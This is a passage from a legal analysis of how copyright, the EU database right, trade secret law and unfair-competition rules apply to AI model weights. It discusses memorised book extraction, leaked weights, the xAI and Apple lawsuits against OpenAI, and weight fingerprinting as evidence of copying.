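The article predicts that courts will ask how easily someone can extract the work. Llama 3.1 70B reliably produces the Harry Potter book from a short prompt, so a court would probably find a copy in the weights. It would probably find no copy of *Sandman Slim*. Works that emerge only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts are harder to judge. If the model contains a passage that emerges once in a thousand attempts, it is hard to explain why it doesn't also contain the other 999 outputs. Being able to produce a text isn't enough, since Microsoft Word can produce any novel and nobody thinks it contains them all. But the memorised passage might be far more probable than any of the other outputs, with a probability of one in a thousand compared with one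 in a hundred million for each of them. The article tentatively concludes that there is probably no copy if extraction takes thousands of attempts.

Under this test, better search methods could make a lawful weights file infringing even though the weights haven't changed. For example, beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step, can often recover in one run a passage that random sampling would produce once in a thousand tries.

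Munich Regional Court I gave much less weight to ease of extraction. It held that a copy exists even if perceiving the work takes special knowledge or full access to the parameters. Ease of extraction did matter to GEMA's separate claim that Suno had made the songs "available to the public". The court rejected that claim because a user who may need 176 attempts to get a song can't get it whenever they choose.

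A copy in the weights could still be lawful in the United States. Two federal trial courts held in 2025 that training language models on books was fair use, and similar arguments might protect a copy that never leaves the model. A court might also dismiss a copy as trivial if users can hardly reach it. The Munich judges rejected fair use when they applied American law to Suno's training, but their view doesn't bind American courts. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* says that only collecting societies can bring claims about American training before a German court this way.

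### Whether a developer can clean up afterwards

Developers can filter a model's outputs or try to remove a work from the weights by further training (unlearning). Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that neither cures infringement. They argue that the infringement was complete when the developer copied the work without permission, just as a thief who returns stolen goods has still stolen them. They also argue that the weights remain an infringing copy, because the file is stable and someone with the right tools can still recover the work from it.

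The second argument works well against filters, which leave the weights unchanged, but less well against unlearning. Utsunomiya and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that unlearning succeeds perfectly, so that the model responds to every input exactly like one that was never trained on the work. But nobody could extract the work by prompting such a model, so it is hard to see what would make its weights a copy. The developer would still be liable for its earlier conduct, but distributing the cleaned weights might be lawful. In practice, unlearning falls well short of this. Complete removal is very difficult and may be impossible, and attempts can damage the model's other abilities.

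### Why publishing the weights increases the risk

A company that offers its model as a service can put a filter between the weights and the user, but copyrighted text can still get through. In a January 2026 paper, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extracted copyrighted books from four commercial models. They needed prompts designed to defeat the safeguards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. A filter still makes extraction harder and helps the company argue that any copy in the model is trivial. The company can also change the filter the same day a new complaint arrives.

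A developer that publishes weights can't rely on an output filter, because users run the model on their own machines. They choose how the model selects tokens and how many attempts to make. They can also train it further, which sometimes brings out memorised text that the original model would not produce. Users may therefore be able to extract a work easily from the weights even if it is hard to extract from a hosted service.

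Publication also increases the number of possible infringements, because every download is a new copy, and the people who download the file may be liable too. The reasoning in the Suno case would apply to a German hosting company that ran a downloaded model containing the songs, even if it had no part in the training. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* argues that there is no good policy reason to expose open-weight developers to more liability than closed ones, but that a strict application of the law would do so.

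The developer also cannot undo the release. Suno could comply with the order on storage by keeping the songs out of any weights on German servers. An open-weight developer could delete its own files and publish a cleaned version, but the old version would remain on other people's machines. American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, as the New York Times has requested in its case against OpenAI, but such an order would do little about copies held by thousands of strangers.

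The same is true of leaked weights, but in that case the authors' rights could help the developer. Even if the developer owns no copyright in the weights, a novelist whose book is in them could send a takedown notice to the platform hosting them. The developer would then depend on someone else showing that its own model infringes copyright.

### Arguing as owner and as defendant

A developer sued by authors wants to argue that its weights contain statistical patterns and no copyrighted works. If the weights leak, it also wants to argue that copyright protects them. How much these positions conflict depends on what the developer claims to own.

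A developer could claim copyright in the weights as a computer program that its engineers created. It could do so without admitting that the weights contain copies of novels, since a program can be an original work without containing anyone else's. But developers usually defend themselves against infringement claims by arguing that the weights only record patterns an algorithm found in other people's writing. That defence would undermine the copyright claim, because such patterns can hardly express the engineers' own creative choices.

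The conflict is sharper if the developer claims that the weights embody its own training material. Suppose the weights leak from the company that trained a model on 20,000 sample letters by its lawyers, and the company proves in court that short prompts make the model reproduce 500 of those letters. That would be good evidence that the weights contain copies of them. But the Copyright Act uses the same definition of "fixed" for an owner's work and for an infringing copy, so the company would have conceded that weights can contain copies. It would also have shown the owners of the web pages it trained on how to look for copies of their own work.

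Each of those people would still have to prove that the model had memorised their own work, but the company could no longer argue that weights never contain copies. American procedure allows a party to make inconsistent arguments in the alternative, but the authors' lawyers would certainly quote the company's experts. In Munich, the company could support its claim with two rulings that GEMA won against AI developers. More than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI are pending in the United States, so a developer would try this only if it badly wanted its letters back.

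## Whether the European database right covers weights

Unlike copyright, the European database right doesn't require a developer to find a human author for the weights, because it protects investment. The European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1996), which created the right, gives as one reason that databases take considerable resources to make but others can copy them "at a fraction of the cost". Weights are also expensive to make and much cheaper to copy.

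The directive protects a file only if it is a database as the directive defines the term and the developer has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting its contents. Weights probably fail both conditions. The CJEU has not ruled on the question, and *Copyright the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) still listed it among the key issues about AI models. But *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (White, 2025), a doctoral thesis that examines the question at length, concludes that models are unlikely to qualify. *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), by the French law firm Dreyfus, reaches the same view.

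### Whether a weight is an independent item

The directive defines a database as a collection of "independent works, data or other materials" that are arranged systematically or methodically and are individually accessible. Its preamble says the materials can be numbers.

Individual access to the weights is easy to show. A weights file stores its numbers in named blocks, and common formats begin with an index of where each block starts, so a line of code can retrieve any weight. Dreyfus says that a model does not consist of individually accessible data, but that seems wrong for a weights file.

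The independence requirement is harder to meet. In *Fixtures Marketing v OPAP* (2004) (C-444/02), a Greek betting company had used the fixture lists of the English and Scottish football leagues without a licence. The CJEU held that materials are independent if they can be separated from one another without affecting their informative or other value. The fixture lists met this test because the date, time and teams of a single match are useful to someone who wants to bet on it. A single weight seems to fail it, because knowing that one number in the fortieth layer of a network is 0.0173 is useless without the rest of the model. White describes this as the consensus in the literature, although he notes that a group led by Josef Drexl thought, without explaining why, that complex models might need a different assessment.

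The CJEU relaxed the test in *Freistaat Bayern v Verlag Esterbauer* (C-490/14, 2015). An Austrian publisher had scanned Bavaria's official maps and taken information about cycling and skating routes for its own maps. The publisher argued that an item such as the symbol for a church at a certain grid point is worth almost nothing off the map. The court held that a combination of several pieces of information can count as one item. An item can lose value when extracted and still count, as long as it keeps some informative value of its own, which can be its value to any interested third party. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this ruling to the same maps in *TK 50 II* (2016). Wolters Kluwer's *20 years after the birth of the Database Directive* criticises the CJEU's reasoning for "conceptual laxity", because the court seems to treat independent commercial value as sufficient.

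In a 2024 Wolters Kluwer post, Nuno Sousa e Silva relies on the map ruling to argue that a file of weights is a database if some people see value in the weights. But those people usually value the whole file, and a single item is not a collection. Counting each weight as an item instead gives billions of items, but none is informative alone.

A developer would need to find parts of intermediate size that are useful on their own. The best candidate is probably the table of word vectors, where each row is a list of numbers representing one token. Two rows are enough to estimate how similar two words' meanings are, and researchers have long published such tables separately. Chambers accepts that a structured store of such vectors may qualify for the database right. But in a large language model, this table is a small part of the file. Most of the other weights belong to layers that process the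 previous layer's output, and they are of little use elsewhere.

White acknowledges that a neural network may still work, though slightly less well, after someone removes some of its connections. This doesn't make the weights independent, because the removed numbers still convey no information to anyone.

He also argues that the directive was meant to encourage collections of information that people could consult, whereas a model makes predictions and its developer often keeps its contents secret. The point about prediction is reasonable, but secrecy is a weak objection because the right must also cover unpublished databases. Under Article 10, the right starts when the maker completes the database, and a separate rule extends the term if the maker publishes it later.

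The directive also excludes computer programs used to make or operate a database. White infers from the EU's separate software directive that the two laws were meant to protect different things. A developer who claimed copyright in its weights as a computer program would therefore find it harder to claim database protection for the same file.

### Whether training obtains numbers or creates them

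A collection can be a database and still get no protection. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004) (C-203/02), the body that organised British racing sued a bookmaker for using its lists of races and runners. The CJEU held that investment in "obtaining" contents means investment in finding and collecting existing materials, not in creating them. The Board's spending on deciding when and where each race would take place and which horses would run therefore did not count. Football leagues lost for the same reason, although their fixture lists were databases.

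When the racing case returned to the English Court of Appeal in 2005, the Board argued that it had only gathered information from owners about which horses they meant to run. The court disagreed, according to 5RB's *British Horse Racing Board v William Hill Organization Ltd*, a case note from a London barristers' chambers. Only the Board could issue the official list, and its approval made the list new material. So a database maker can create data even from information that other people supplied.

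This condition is a serious problem for developers, because most of what they spend on a training run pays for calculating the weights. Sousa e Silva admits that it is "hard to satisfy" and offers two ways around it. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) follows him in saying that the right could arguably protect weights, and extends this view to fine-tuned weights.

One of his suggestions is that weights are only numbers, which already exist both in the abstract and in the training data, so training collects and organises them. But in the one-weight model described earlier, training produced a 3 from data that contained a 2 and a 6 but no 3. The 3 did exist as an abstract number, but so did "2.30 pm" before the Board chose it as the time of a race. If abstract existence were enough, nobody could ever create data and the CJEU's distinction would disappear.

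He also suggests that weights represent existing information in a different format. This is more plausible, because models do memorise songs and books. But the developer needs a collection of items that it obtained and that can be retrieved one by one. The songs could meet the first condition because they existed before training, but they are spread across the parameters and nobody can list which ones the model has memorised. The weights can be retrieved one by one, but training created them. The argument therefore seems to work only if the songs count as the contents for the first condition and the weights for the second.

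A developer might do better to compare training with measurement, although weights are not simply a record of what is in the text. In 2013 the English Court of Appeal held that people who record goals and other events at football matches obtain data rather than create it. The developer could similarly argue that training records patterns already in the text. But two people at the same match will record the same goal, whereas two training runs on the same text produce different weights if they start from different random values.

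The comparison with a database works better for some older kinds of model. Unlike a large language model, a support vector machine, which sorts examples into classes, keeps some of its training examples and uses them to draw the boundary between the classes. White reports the legal scholar Jean-Marc Deltorn's suggestion that the database right might protect these retained examples, since the algorithm selects rather than calculates them. White replies that one such example means nothing without the others, but that is not always true, because a retained example might be a patient's measurements, which a doctor could find informative.

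Spending on verification is unlikely to bring weights under the database right. The CJEU defined such spending as the cost of checking that the information in a database is reliable, and excluded checks made while the maker was still creating the data. Developers spend heavily on testing finished models, but they test how the model behaves. An individual weight does not record a fact, so nobody can check its accuracy.

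"Presentation" means arranging the contents and making each of them accessible. Sousa e Silva quotes the law professor Matthias Leistner, who thinks that costly structuring of raw data might count. Training produces a new set of numbers rather than a better-ordered dataset, although it could be described as structuring the dataset. The software that saves the file arranges the weights automatically and at little cost. White therefore treats their arrangement as part of creating the model.

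The training dataset is a much better candidate for the database right than the weights. According to Chambers' German chapter, the right typically protects training datasets, although *Position Statement on IP Law and Artificial Intelligence* (Drexl and Hilty, 2021) calls the exact requirements "disputed and unclear". Text that a developer finds, filters and checks is existing material, but synthetic text that it generates for training may count as newly created and so fall outside the right. Even if the dataset is protected, someone who copies the weights takes only the parts of it that the model has memorised.

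### What the right would give a developer

If a court accepted weights as a protected database, the developer could stop others from extracting or re-utilising all or a substantial part of them. Extraction means transferring the contents to another medium, even temporarily, so it would include copying the file to a hard drive and probably loading it into a chip's memory. Re-utilisation means making the contents available to the public, for example by posting them on a forum.

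The right would bind people who had no contract with the developer, and the directive has no exception for those who copy in good faith. It would still apply after the weights were published, because the CJEU held in the racing case that others need the maker's permission even if the maker has opened the database to the public. Sousa e Silva thinks this could help developers enforce open-source licences.

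The right lasts 15 years from the 1 January after the maker completes the database, or after first publication if the maker publishes it within that term. Protection for a model completed in 2026 and kept secret would end at the start of 2042, long after the model had become obsolete. A substantial new investment in changing the contents, which the maker must prove, starts a new term for the resulting database. Sousa e Silva suggests that retraining or fine-tuning could qualify.

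The Database Directive lets member states choose the remedies, as long as they are "appropriate". In the map case, Bavaria asked for an injunction and damages. A 2004 EU directive on enforcement also requires that courts be able to grant interim injunctions, which can take days or weeks to obtain. A judge would probably hesitate to grant one based on a right that no court had recognised in weights.

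The CJEU added a limit to the database right in *CV-Online Latvia v Melons* (C-762/19, 2021). A search engine had copied job advertisements from a Latvian website and let its own users search them. The court classified this as extraction and re-utilisation, but said that the website could forbid it only if its chance of recovering its investment was put at risk. National courts must balance that risk against the interests of users and competitors. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Access to information and competition concerns enter the sui generis rights infringement* (2021) describes this as a change of tone from many earlier judgments.

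A rival that sells access to a copied model would probably fail this test because it takes paying customers from the developer, but a student who runs a leaked copy at home might pass. The court also referred to investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. So a developer who persuaded a court that it had invested substantially in presentation would have to show a threat to that investment, and could not just point to the cost of training.

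### Who can hold the right

Article 11 of the directive limits the right to nationals and residents of the EU and to companies formed under a member state's law. A company must also have its registered office, central administration or principal place of business in the EU. If it has only a registered office there, its operations must have a genuine and continuing link with a member state's economy.

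This excludes OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, and Moonshot AI and MiniMax in China, at least for models the parent companies make themselves. A subsidiary in Dublin or Paris might qualify for a model it made, but it would have to do more than carry out the parent's instructions. The directive's preamble describes the maker as whoever takes the initiative and the risk of investing, and it excludes subcontractors.

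The EU can extend the right to other countries by agreement, but under the directive's preamble it should do so only for countries that offer comparable protection. The United States has no such right. Congress considered several database bills in the years after the directive but passed none. The German legal scholar Beurskens describes the EU's right as still unique in the world.

Britain implemented the directive in its Database Regulations of 1997, according to Swan Turton's *Database protection narrowed*, and kept the right after leaving the EU. For databases made since the start of 2021, the British right is open only to British nationals, residents and businesses, and the EU right no longer covers them. A developer based only in London could therefore claim protection in Britain but not in France. It would face the same two conditions, although Britain's higher courts may now depart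 from the CJEU's case law.

### A Paris laboratory and a Californian one

Suppose a French company based in Paris trains a model with 70 billion weights. It spends €5 million on collecting and filtering text, €40 million on computing for training, and €20,000 on indexing and storing the finished file. An employee sells the file to a rival in Berlin, which fine-tunes the model on German contracts and sells access to it online.

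The Paris company qualifies under Article 11, but its claim would probably fail. To show that the file is a database, it would rely on the map ruling and on its table of word vectors, but a German court would probably find that most of the weights mean nothing on their own. Its spending is a bigger problem. It spent €40 million on creating the weights, which does not count, and €5 million on a different database, the training text, which the rival did not take. The €20,000 it spent on presenting the weights counts, but is hardly substantial.

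If the court accepted Sousa e Silva's view instead, the rival would have infringed when it copied the file onto its servers in Berlin. Selling access is less clearly re-utilisation, since customers receive answers, not the weights. The rival competes with the Paris company, so the limit from the Latvian case would not help it much.

Fine-tuning would not change the fact that the rival had copied the weights, but it could matter if the rival later published its version. Sousa e Silva thinks the right covers a derivative database that still uses a substantial part of the original. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the additions separately, so the published version would plainly contain the original. Other methods change nearly every weight slightly. The rival could then argue that it had published almost none of the original weights, and the Paris company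 would have to persuade the court that a slightly altered weight is still part of its database.

If the owner is a Californian company that trained the model itself, the claim fails under Article 11, so the court does not have to decide whether weights are a database or what the training money paid for. The company would have to rely on another law, most obviously trade secret law, even though the copying took place in Germany and the harm is the same.

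## How trade secret law protects weights, and when it stops

A Californian company can bring a trade secret claim in Germany even though it cannot hold the European database right. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943) protects anyone who lawfully controls a secret, wherever they are based. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) gives owners a similar claim in the federal courts. Neither law requires an author or a particular kind of investment. But both stop protecting weights once they become generally known, even if a thief published them.

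### Why closed weights fit the definition

Under section 1839 of title 18 of the US Code, almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must be valuable because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The directive sets nearly the same conditions. Sarah Tishler, a trade secret lawyer, writes that frontier model weights "comfortably satisfy" the American conditions (Beck Reed Riden, *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*).

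Weights are in some ways easier to protect than the know-how behind them. Two laboratories often discover the same training technique, and neither can then stop the other from using it, but they will not arrive at the same weights by accident. Weights are also easier to identify in court. Many American judges require the owner to describe the secret with "sufficient particularity", which, as Beck Reed Riden points out, is hard for an AI system that its own designers do not fully understand. The owner of a weights file can give the court its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if any number in the file changes.

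A developer that fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model has a weaker trade secret claim. Its finished weights may be secret, but anyone can download the original, so the secret is only the difference between the two. If the fine-tuning added little to the original model, keeping the new weights secret has little value.

The value of closed weights comes from secrecy, since a rival with the file could sell the same service without paying for the training. Trade secrets have no fixed term, but once free models are better than an old closed one, the owner may struggle to show that anyone would profit from having the old model's weights.

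### Reasonable measures

Trade secret law does not require perfect security. In *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers hired by an unknown party photographed a half-built chemical plant from the air, and their pictures could reveal a secret process. A federal appeals court held that this was improper and that du Pont did not have to put a roof over the building site. An AI developer can meet the legal standard with defences that an intelligence service would get through. Statutory security duties for frontier developers apply separately.

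xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer, Xuechen Li, gives an idea of what companies rely on. Elon Musk's AI company listed security training, background checks, disk encryption and a written security policy. Employees signed confidentiality agreements and, when they left, a certificate that they had returned everything. In a later complaint, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, xAI added that it let only a small group see the code of its Grok models and monitored unusual downloads. The judge who issued a restraining order against Li found that xAI was likely to win its trade secret claim, so ordinary corporate security was apparently enough at that early stage.

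Storing weights with a cloud provider or a partner who hosts the model does not destroy their secrecy if the contract obliges the recipient to keep them confidential. The developer must still protect the weights in practice, for example by encrypting stored copies and recording who has access. There is no fixed limit on the number of recipients, but a developer who sends the weights to thousands of applicants on a standard form, without checking any of them, will find it harder to argue that the weights are secret.

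Weights on users' devices are much more exposed. A phone app that works offline has to contain its model, and a skilled user can look for the file. Under section 1839, reverse engineering (taking a product apart to see how it works) is not an improper means of learning a secret. The directive also allows it for someone who lawfully has the product, unless a valid legal duty forbids it. A developer can encrypt the file and ban extraction in the licence, but American law is unsettled on whether breaking such a standard-form clause counts as improper means. If the app stores its weights unencrypted, a court may well decide that they were readily available to anyone who bought it.

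### Who is liable

Under the DTSA, a person can misappropriate a trade secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it. The statute's definition of improper means includes theft, bribery, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or persuading someone else to breach one. An insider who copies weights onto a hard drive is therefore liable, and so is a rival who pays her to do it.

A later recipient is liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that the secret came from someone who obtained it improperly or owed a duty to protect it. Suppose that in March a start-up buys a model from a consultant who says it is his own, and puts it into its product. In June the real developer writes that the weights are stolen and encloses a comparison of the files. If the consultant's story was believable, the start-up probably owes nothing for its use up to June, but it would face liability if it kept using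 the model. The directive has a similar rule for people who "ought, under the circumstances, to have known".

If copyright covered weights, the start-up would be liable from the first copy. Trade secret law is more lenient toward people who act in good faith, and this matters more each time a file is passed on. Someone who buys a frontier model on a hard drive from a stranger has every reason to be suspicious, but someone who downloads a renamed and slightly retrained version from Hugging Face may have no reason to be. Tishler raises a similar problem with models built by distillation and then released, and observes that lawmakers had in mind intermediaries who were identifiable people and companies.

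### What a court can order

The DTSA's fastest remedy is seizure without notice to the other side. A judge can send federal marshals to take a hard drive before its holder knows about the case, but only in "extraordinary circumstances". The developer must show, among other things, that the holder would hide or destroy the material if warned and that an ordinary injunction would not work. It must also show that the holder took the secret by improper means or conspired to do so, which rules out seizing the servers of an innocent host. The court must hold a hearing within seven days. Seizure is useful when an employee still has the only copy at home, but does little once the file is on servers in several countries.

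Injunctions are more common and can also come quickly. xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025. At a hearing on 2 September, his lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a restraining order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). An injunction can bar someone from using or passing on the weights, but it cannot simply bar an engineer from taking a job with a competitor.

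Damages could be large. The developer can claim its losses plus any further gain to the defendant, or a reasonable royalty, and the court can add up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. For weights, the obvious measure is the training cost that the thief avoided, but American appeals courts disagree about when an owner can recover avoided costs. In 2020 the appeals court in Chicago upheld $140 million for avoided development costs in a software case under Wisconsin law. The appeals court in New York threw out a $285 million award under the DTSA in 2023, because the owner still had its secret and an injunction had stopped the defendant from using it. On that reasoning, a developer who stops a thief early might recover much less than the model cost to train.

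The DTSA provides no takedown notice for a developer to send when a stranger posts its weights online. The website hosting them is also shielded by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act from most claims over what its users post. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property claims, but under its own terms the DTSA is not an intellectual property law for the purposes of other federal statutes, so the host can usually invoke the shield against a DTSA claim. Many hosts remove stolen files anyway when someone complains.

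The European directive applies more broadly to products that a thief makes. It defines "infringing goods" as goods whose design, functioning, production or marketing significantly benefits from an unlawfully obtained secret. Anyone who knew or should have known about the theft breaks the law by selling, importing or storing them, and a court can order their recall or destruction. A robot that runs on stolen weights seems to fit the definition, even if its maker has retrained them. It is less clear whether an online chatbot does, because it is a service and the directive refers only to goods. A defendant who acted in good faith at first can ask to pay compensation instead, if an injunction would cause disproportionate harm and money would be a reasonable substitute.

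### Theft from abroad

Section 1837 of the US Code extends the law to conduct in other countries if the defendant is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), the Chicago appeals court held that this applies to civil claims. Motorola engineers in Malaysia had taken thousands of documents to Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. Hytera had promoted the resulting radios at American trade shows, which was enough for Motorola to claim profits from sales worldwide.

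Section 1837 would probably cover someone in another country who copies weights from a data centre in Virginia, since part of the theft happens in the United States. Collecting damages would be harder. Hytera did business in the United States, which it could lose by ignoring a judgment, but a company with no American customers or assets can ignore one, and an intelligence service certainly will. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, as they did against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, but they too need to get the defendant into custody.

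### The xAI and Apple cases

The best-known trade secret suits in the AI industry so far are about employees who changed jobs. California refuses to enforce most non-compete clauses, so a company that loses an engineer there has few grounds to sue besides trade secret law. None of the plaintiffs in the three cases below alleges that anyone took a weights file.

The closest case is *xAI v. Li*. Li was one of xAI's first twenty or so engineers and helped train Grok. According to xAI, he copied confidential files from his work laptop on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He had accepted a job at OpenAI. The company alleges that he renamed and compressed the files, deleted his logs, and later admitted the theft in a handwritten document with his lawyer present. The earlier complaint lists model weights among xAI's secrets, but the later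 one describes the copied files as source code, and its more detailed list of secrets covers the architecture, training methods and data-centre plans.

That September xAI also sued OpenAI, arguing that OpenAI had hired several xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. She found that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI induced a theft or misused the material, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026).

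The new version of the case rested on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. His slides allegedly covered training recipes and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, although describing checkpoints is very different from sharing them. Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, dismissed the claim for good on 15 June 2026. In her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, she wrote that asking a candidate about past work is a routine part of hiring. The first slide was marked "confidential", but xAI did not allege that Li had shown that slide. OpenAI's engineers could also have taken the word to refer to Li's promise to keep the recruitment process private.

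Lin added that OpenAI would not have been liable even if it had known. She read "acquisition" in the DTSA to require active conduct, and xAI had alleged only that OpenAI listened passively. This part of the ruling would probably help a company less if the secret were a weights file. An interviewer may hear a secret without wanting to, but a company has to load weights onto its chips deliberately, and running the model is use. A company that received the file and never used it would have a better argument, because possession alone is not misappropriation.

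OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay about $1.04 million towards OpenAI's legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith. A developer that suspects a rival but cannot yet prove anything has to consider the risk of facing a similar request if it sues.

Apple sued OpenAI over hardware on 10 July 2026. Tishler's comparison of the two complaints finds that Apple alleged the active conduct missing from xAI's. One engineer, Chang Liu, allegedly kept an Apple laptop and used a login bug to download files after he had started at OpenAI. OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan, allegedly told job candidates to bring "actual parts" to their interviews. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that they accuse Apple of getting confidential plans from an employee who spent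 six months at OpenAI and then returned to Apple.

The case gives a sense of how fast trade secret litigation moves. Apple asked for a preliminary injunction on 3 August. On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents faster and called Apple's worries about lost evidence "well-taken" (Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*). The next day he said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction but called inspecting every device with Apple secrets on it a "huge ask" (Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026)). On 16 October he approved a compromise in which the defendants promised not to use Apple's information and to give Apple's expert forensic copies of the relevant devices and accounts within 14 days. The compromise did not settle whether anyone took a secret (The Dispute Index's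 *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026)). The trial is due in July 2027, a year after Apple sued (AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026)), and several generations of models may be released and replaced in that time.

### Proving that a stolen file shaped a rival's model

Suppose a rival obtains a developer's weights and sells access to a model it claims to have trained. The developer can see only the model's answers. It needs evidence from the rival's systems to prove its case, but American courts will not order the rival to hand over that evidence until the developer has a plausible complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence from another lawsuit, but Judge Lin refused because a company must investigate before it sues.

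Owners of other technology have overcome this with circumstantial evidence. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company suspected that its former chief executive had used its source code to start a competitor. The competitor demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another senior employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert thought that nobody could have developed the technology in that time, and the judge granted a preliminary injunction. In another case, Autodesk pointed out that a competitor's design software had the same odd bugs as its own.

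Beck Reed Riden warns that such signs are harder to read in AI, where every company keeps releasing models with new abilities. A suspiciously fast release would still be good evidence if the rival clearly lacked the chips to train such a model. Shared quirks are weaker evidence than shared bugs in ordinary software, because a model can acquire another model's quirks through training on its published answers. For example, a chatbot that gives a competitor's name as its own may have been trained on many of the competitor's chatbot conversations that were posted online.

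An unusual quirk shared by two models can be evidence that one was copied from the other. In June 2024 members of a student team at Stanford withdrew their model Llama3-V and apologised after the makers of MiniCPM, a Chinese open-weight model, accused them of copying it. Both models could read ancient Chinese characters on a collection of bamboo strips, and they made the same mistakes. MiniCPM's makers had scanned and labelled the strips and had not published the data. A developer can also plant evidence by training its model to give a strange reply to a secret phrase. If a rival's model gives the same reply, it was probably derived from the developer's weights, because someone who only collected the original model's answers to train their own would be unlikely to have entered the phrase. Further training may erase the planted reply, so a model that doesn't give it could still be a copy.

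The comparison becomes much easier once an expert can examine both files. In what experts call weight fingerprinting, the expert can take a block of a million weights from each model and measure the correlation between the blocks. If the two companies trained independently, the correlation should be close to zero, typically within about 0.001 of it. If the rival took the developer's weights and altered each by a random amount about a tenth as large as the weights' usual spread, the correlation would be about 0.995, which is too high to be explained by chance.

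A thief can try to disguise the file, for example by reordering the units within a layer, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but defeats a simple comparison of the weights. An expert can often undo this by matching each unit in one model to the most similar one in the other. Very long retraining hides the copying better, but it costs money, which removes part of the reason for stealing.

A matching fingerprint proves that two sets of weights have a common origin. If both companies started from the same open-weight model, their weights will match even though nobody has stolen anything. The comparison does not show who copied from whom, who took the file or whether the rival's managers knew, so the developer also needs training logs, emails and dated copies. Fingerprinting will also miss a rival who used stolen training recipes or trained a new model on the outputs of the developer's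 model, because the weights will be different.

### When the secret is gone

Trade secret protection ends when the information becomes generally known. A developer that publishes its weights immediately loses protection for them, although it can keep its unpublished training data and methods secret. If a thief publishes the weights, the developer usually loses protection against everyone else too.

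In 2004, the California Court of Appeal considered whether a trade secret was still protected after it had spread online, in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*. Someone had worked out the secret behind the encryption on DVDs and written a program, DeCSS, that could unlock them. By the time the association asked for an injunction, the program was on websites in many countries, including a copy posted by Andrew Bunner. The court assumed that the original discovery was improper but still refused to stop Bunner from publishing the program, because the information was probably no longer secret.

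The court also accepted that not every posting destroys a secret. A file that appears briefly on an obscure site may never become generally known among people who could use it, so a developer whose weights turn up on a small forum has a reason to act within hours. The secret might also survive if a thief sells the file privately to two buyers, or posts an encrypted copy without the key. But if thousands of people have downloaded a working copy, it hardly matters that most of them lack the hardware to run it.

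The thief still owes damages, which now include the loss of the secret itself, and a judge may stop her from profiting from the head start she gained. Under the directive, a defendant can ask a court to lift an injunction once the information is no longer secret, unless the defendant was responsible for the loss of secrecy. But the thief may be a single engineer who cannot cover the developer's losses, and the companies running the model owe nothing for using information that is now public.

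### Unfair-competition rules for information already shared

China and Japan have rules that do not depend on secrecy in the same way. In 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin over the copied structure and parameters of its comic-face model, relying on the general ban on dishonest business conduct. That ban does not require the information to be secret, so it might help a developer whose model sits inside a phone app, where trade secret law is weak. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, revised in June 2025, has also forbidden businesses since 15 October 2025 to obtain another company's lawfully held data by fraud or by getting round technical protections. Weights are arguably data, but the rule is new and how it applies to them is uncertain.

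Since July 2019, Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act has also protected "shared data with limited access", a substantial accumulation of technical or business information that a company manages electronically and regularly provides to specific people. Parliament had in mind data such as maps and machine records, which a company sells to many customers and so cannot easily call secret. "Specific people" can be anyone who pays a fee. If a developer in Tokyo licenses its weights to 200 companies, each with a password, it could lose a trade secret claim because so many people have the file. It could still win under this rule if a court accepts that numbers calculated by training are accumulated information.

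The Japanese rule used to exclude information that its holder kept secret. This left a gap for data that a company tried to keep secret but that had become publicly known, and an amendment in force since April 2024 closed it by excluding only actual trade secrets. Leaked weights appear to fall within that former gap, but the Act has another exception, for information identical to what the public can get free of charge. A leaked model on a public website fits that exception, so the developer would have to persuade a court that a thief's upload does not count.

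The holder can seek an injunction and damages, but there are no criminal penalties. Japan also protects innocent buyers more than American trade secret law does. A company that buys the data in good faith and later learns that the seller stole it can keep using it, but generally may not pass it on beyond what the original purchase allowed.

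## Copying a model through its answers

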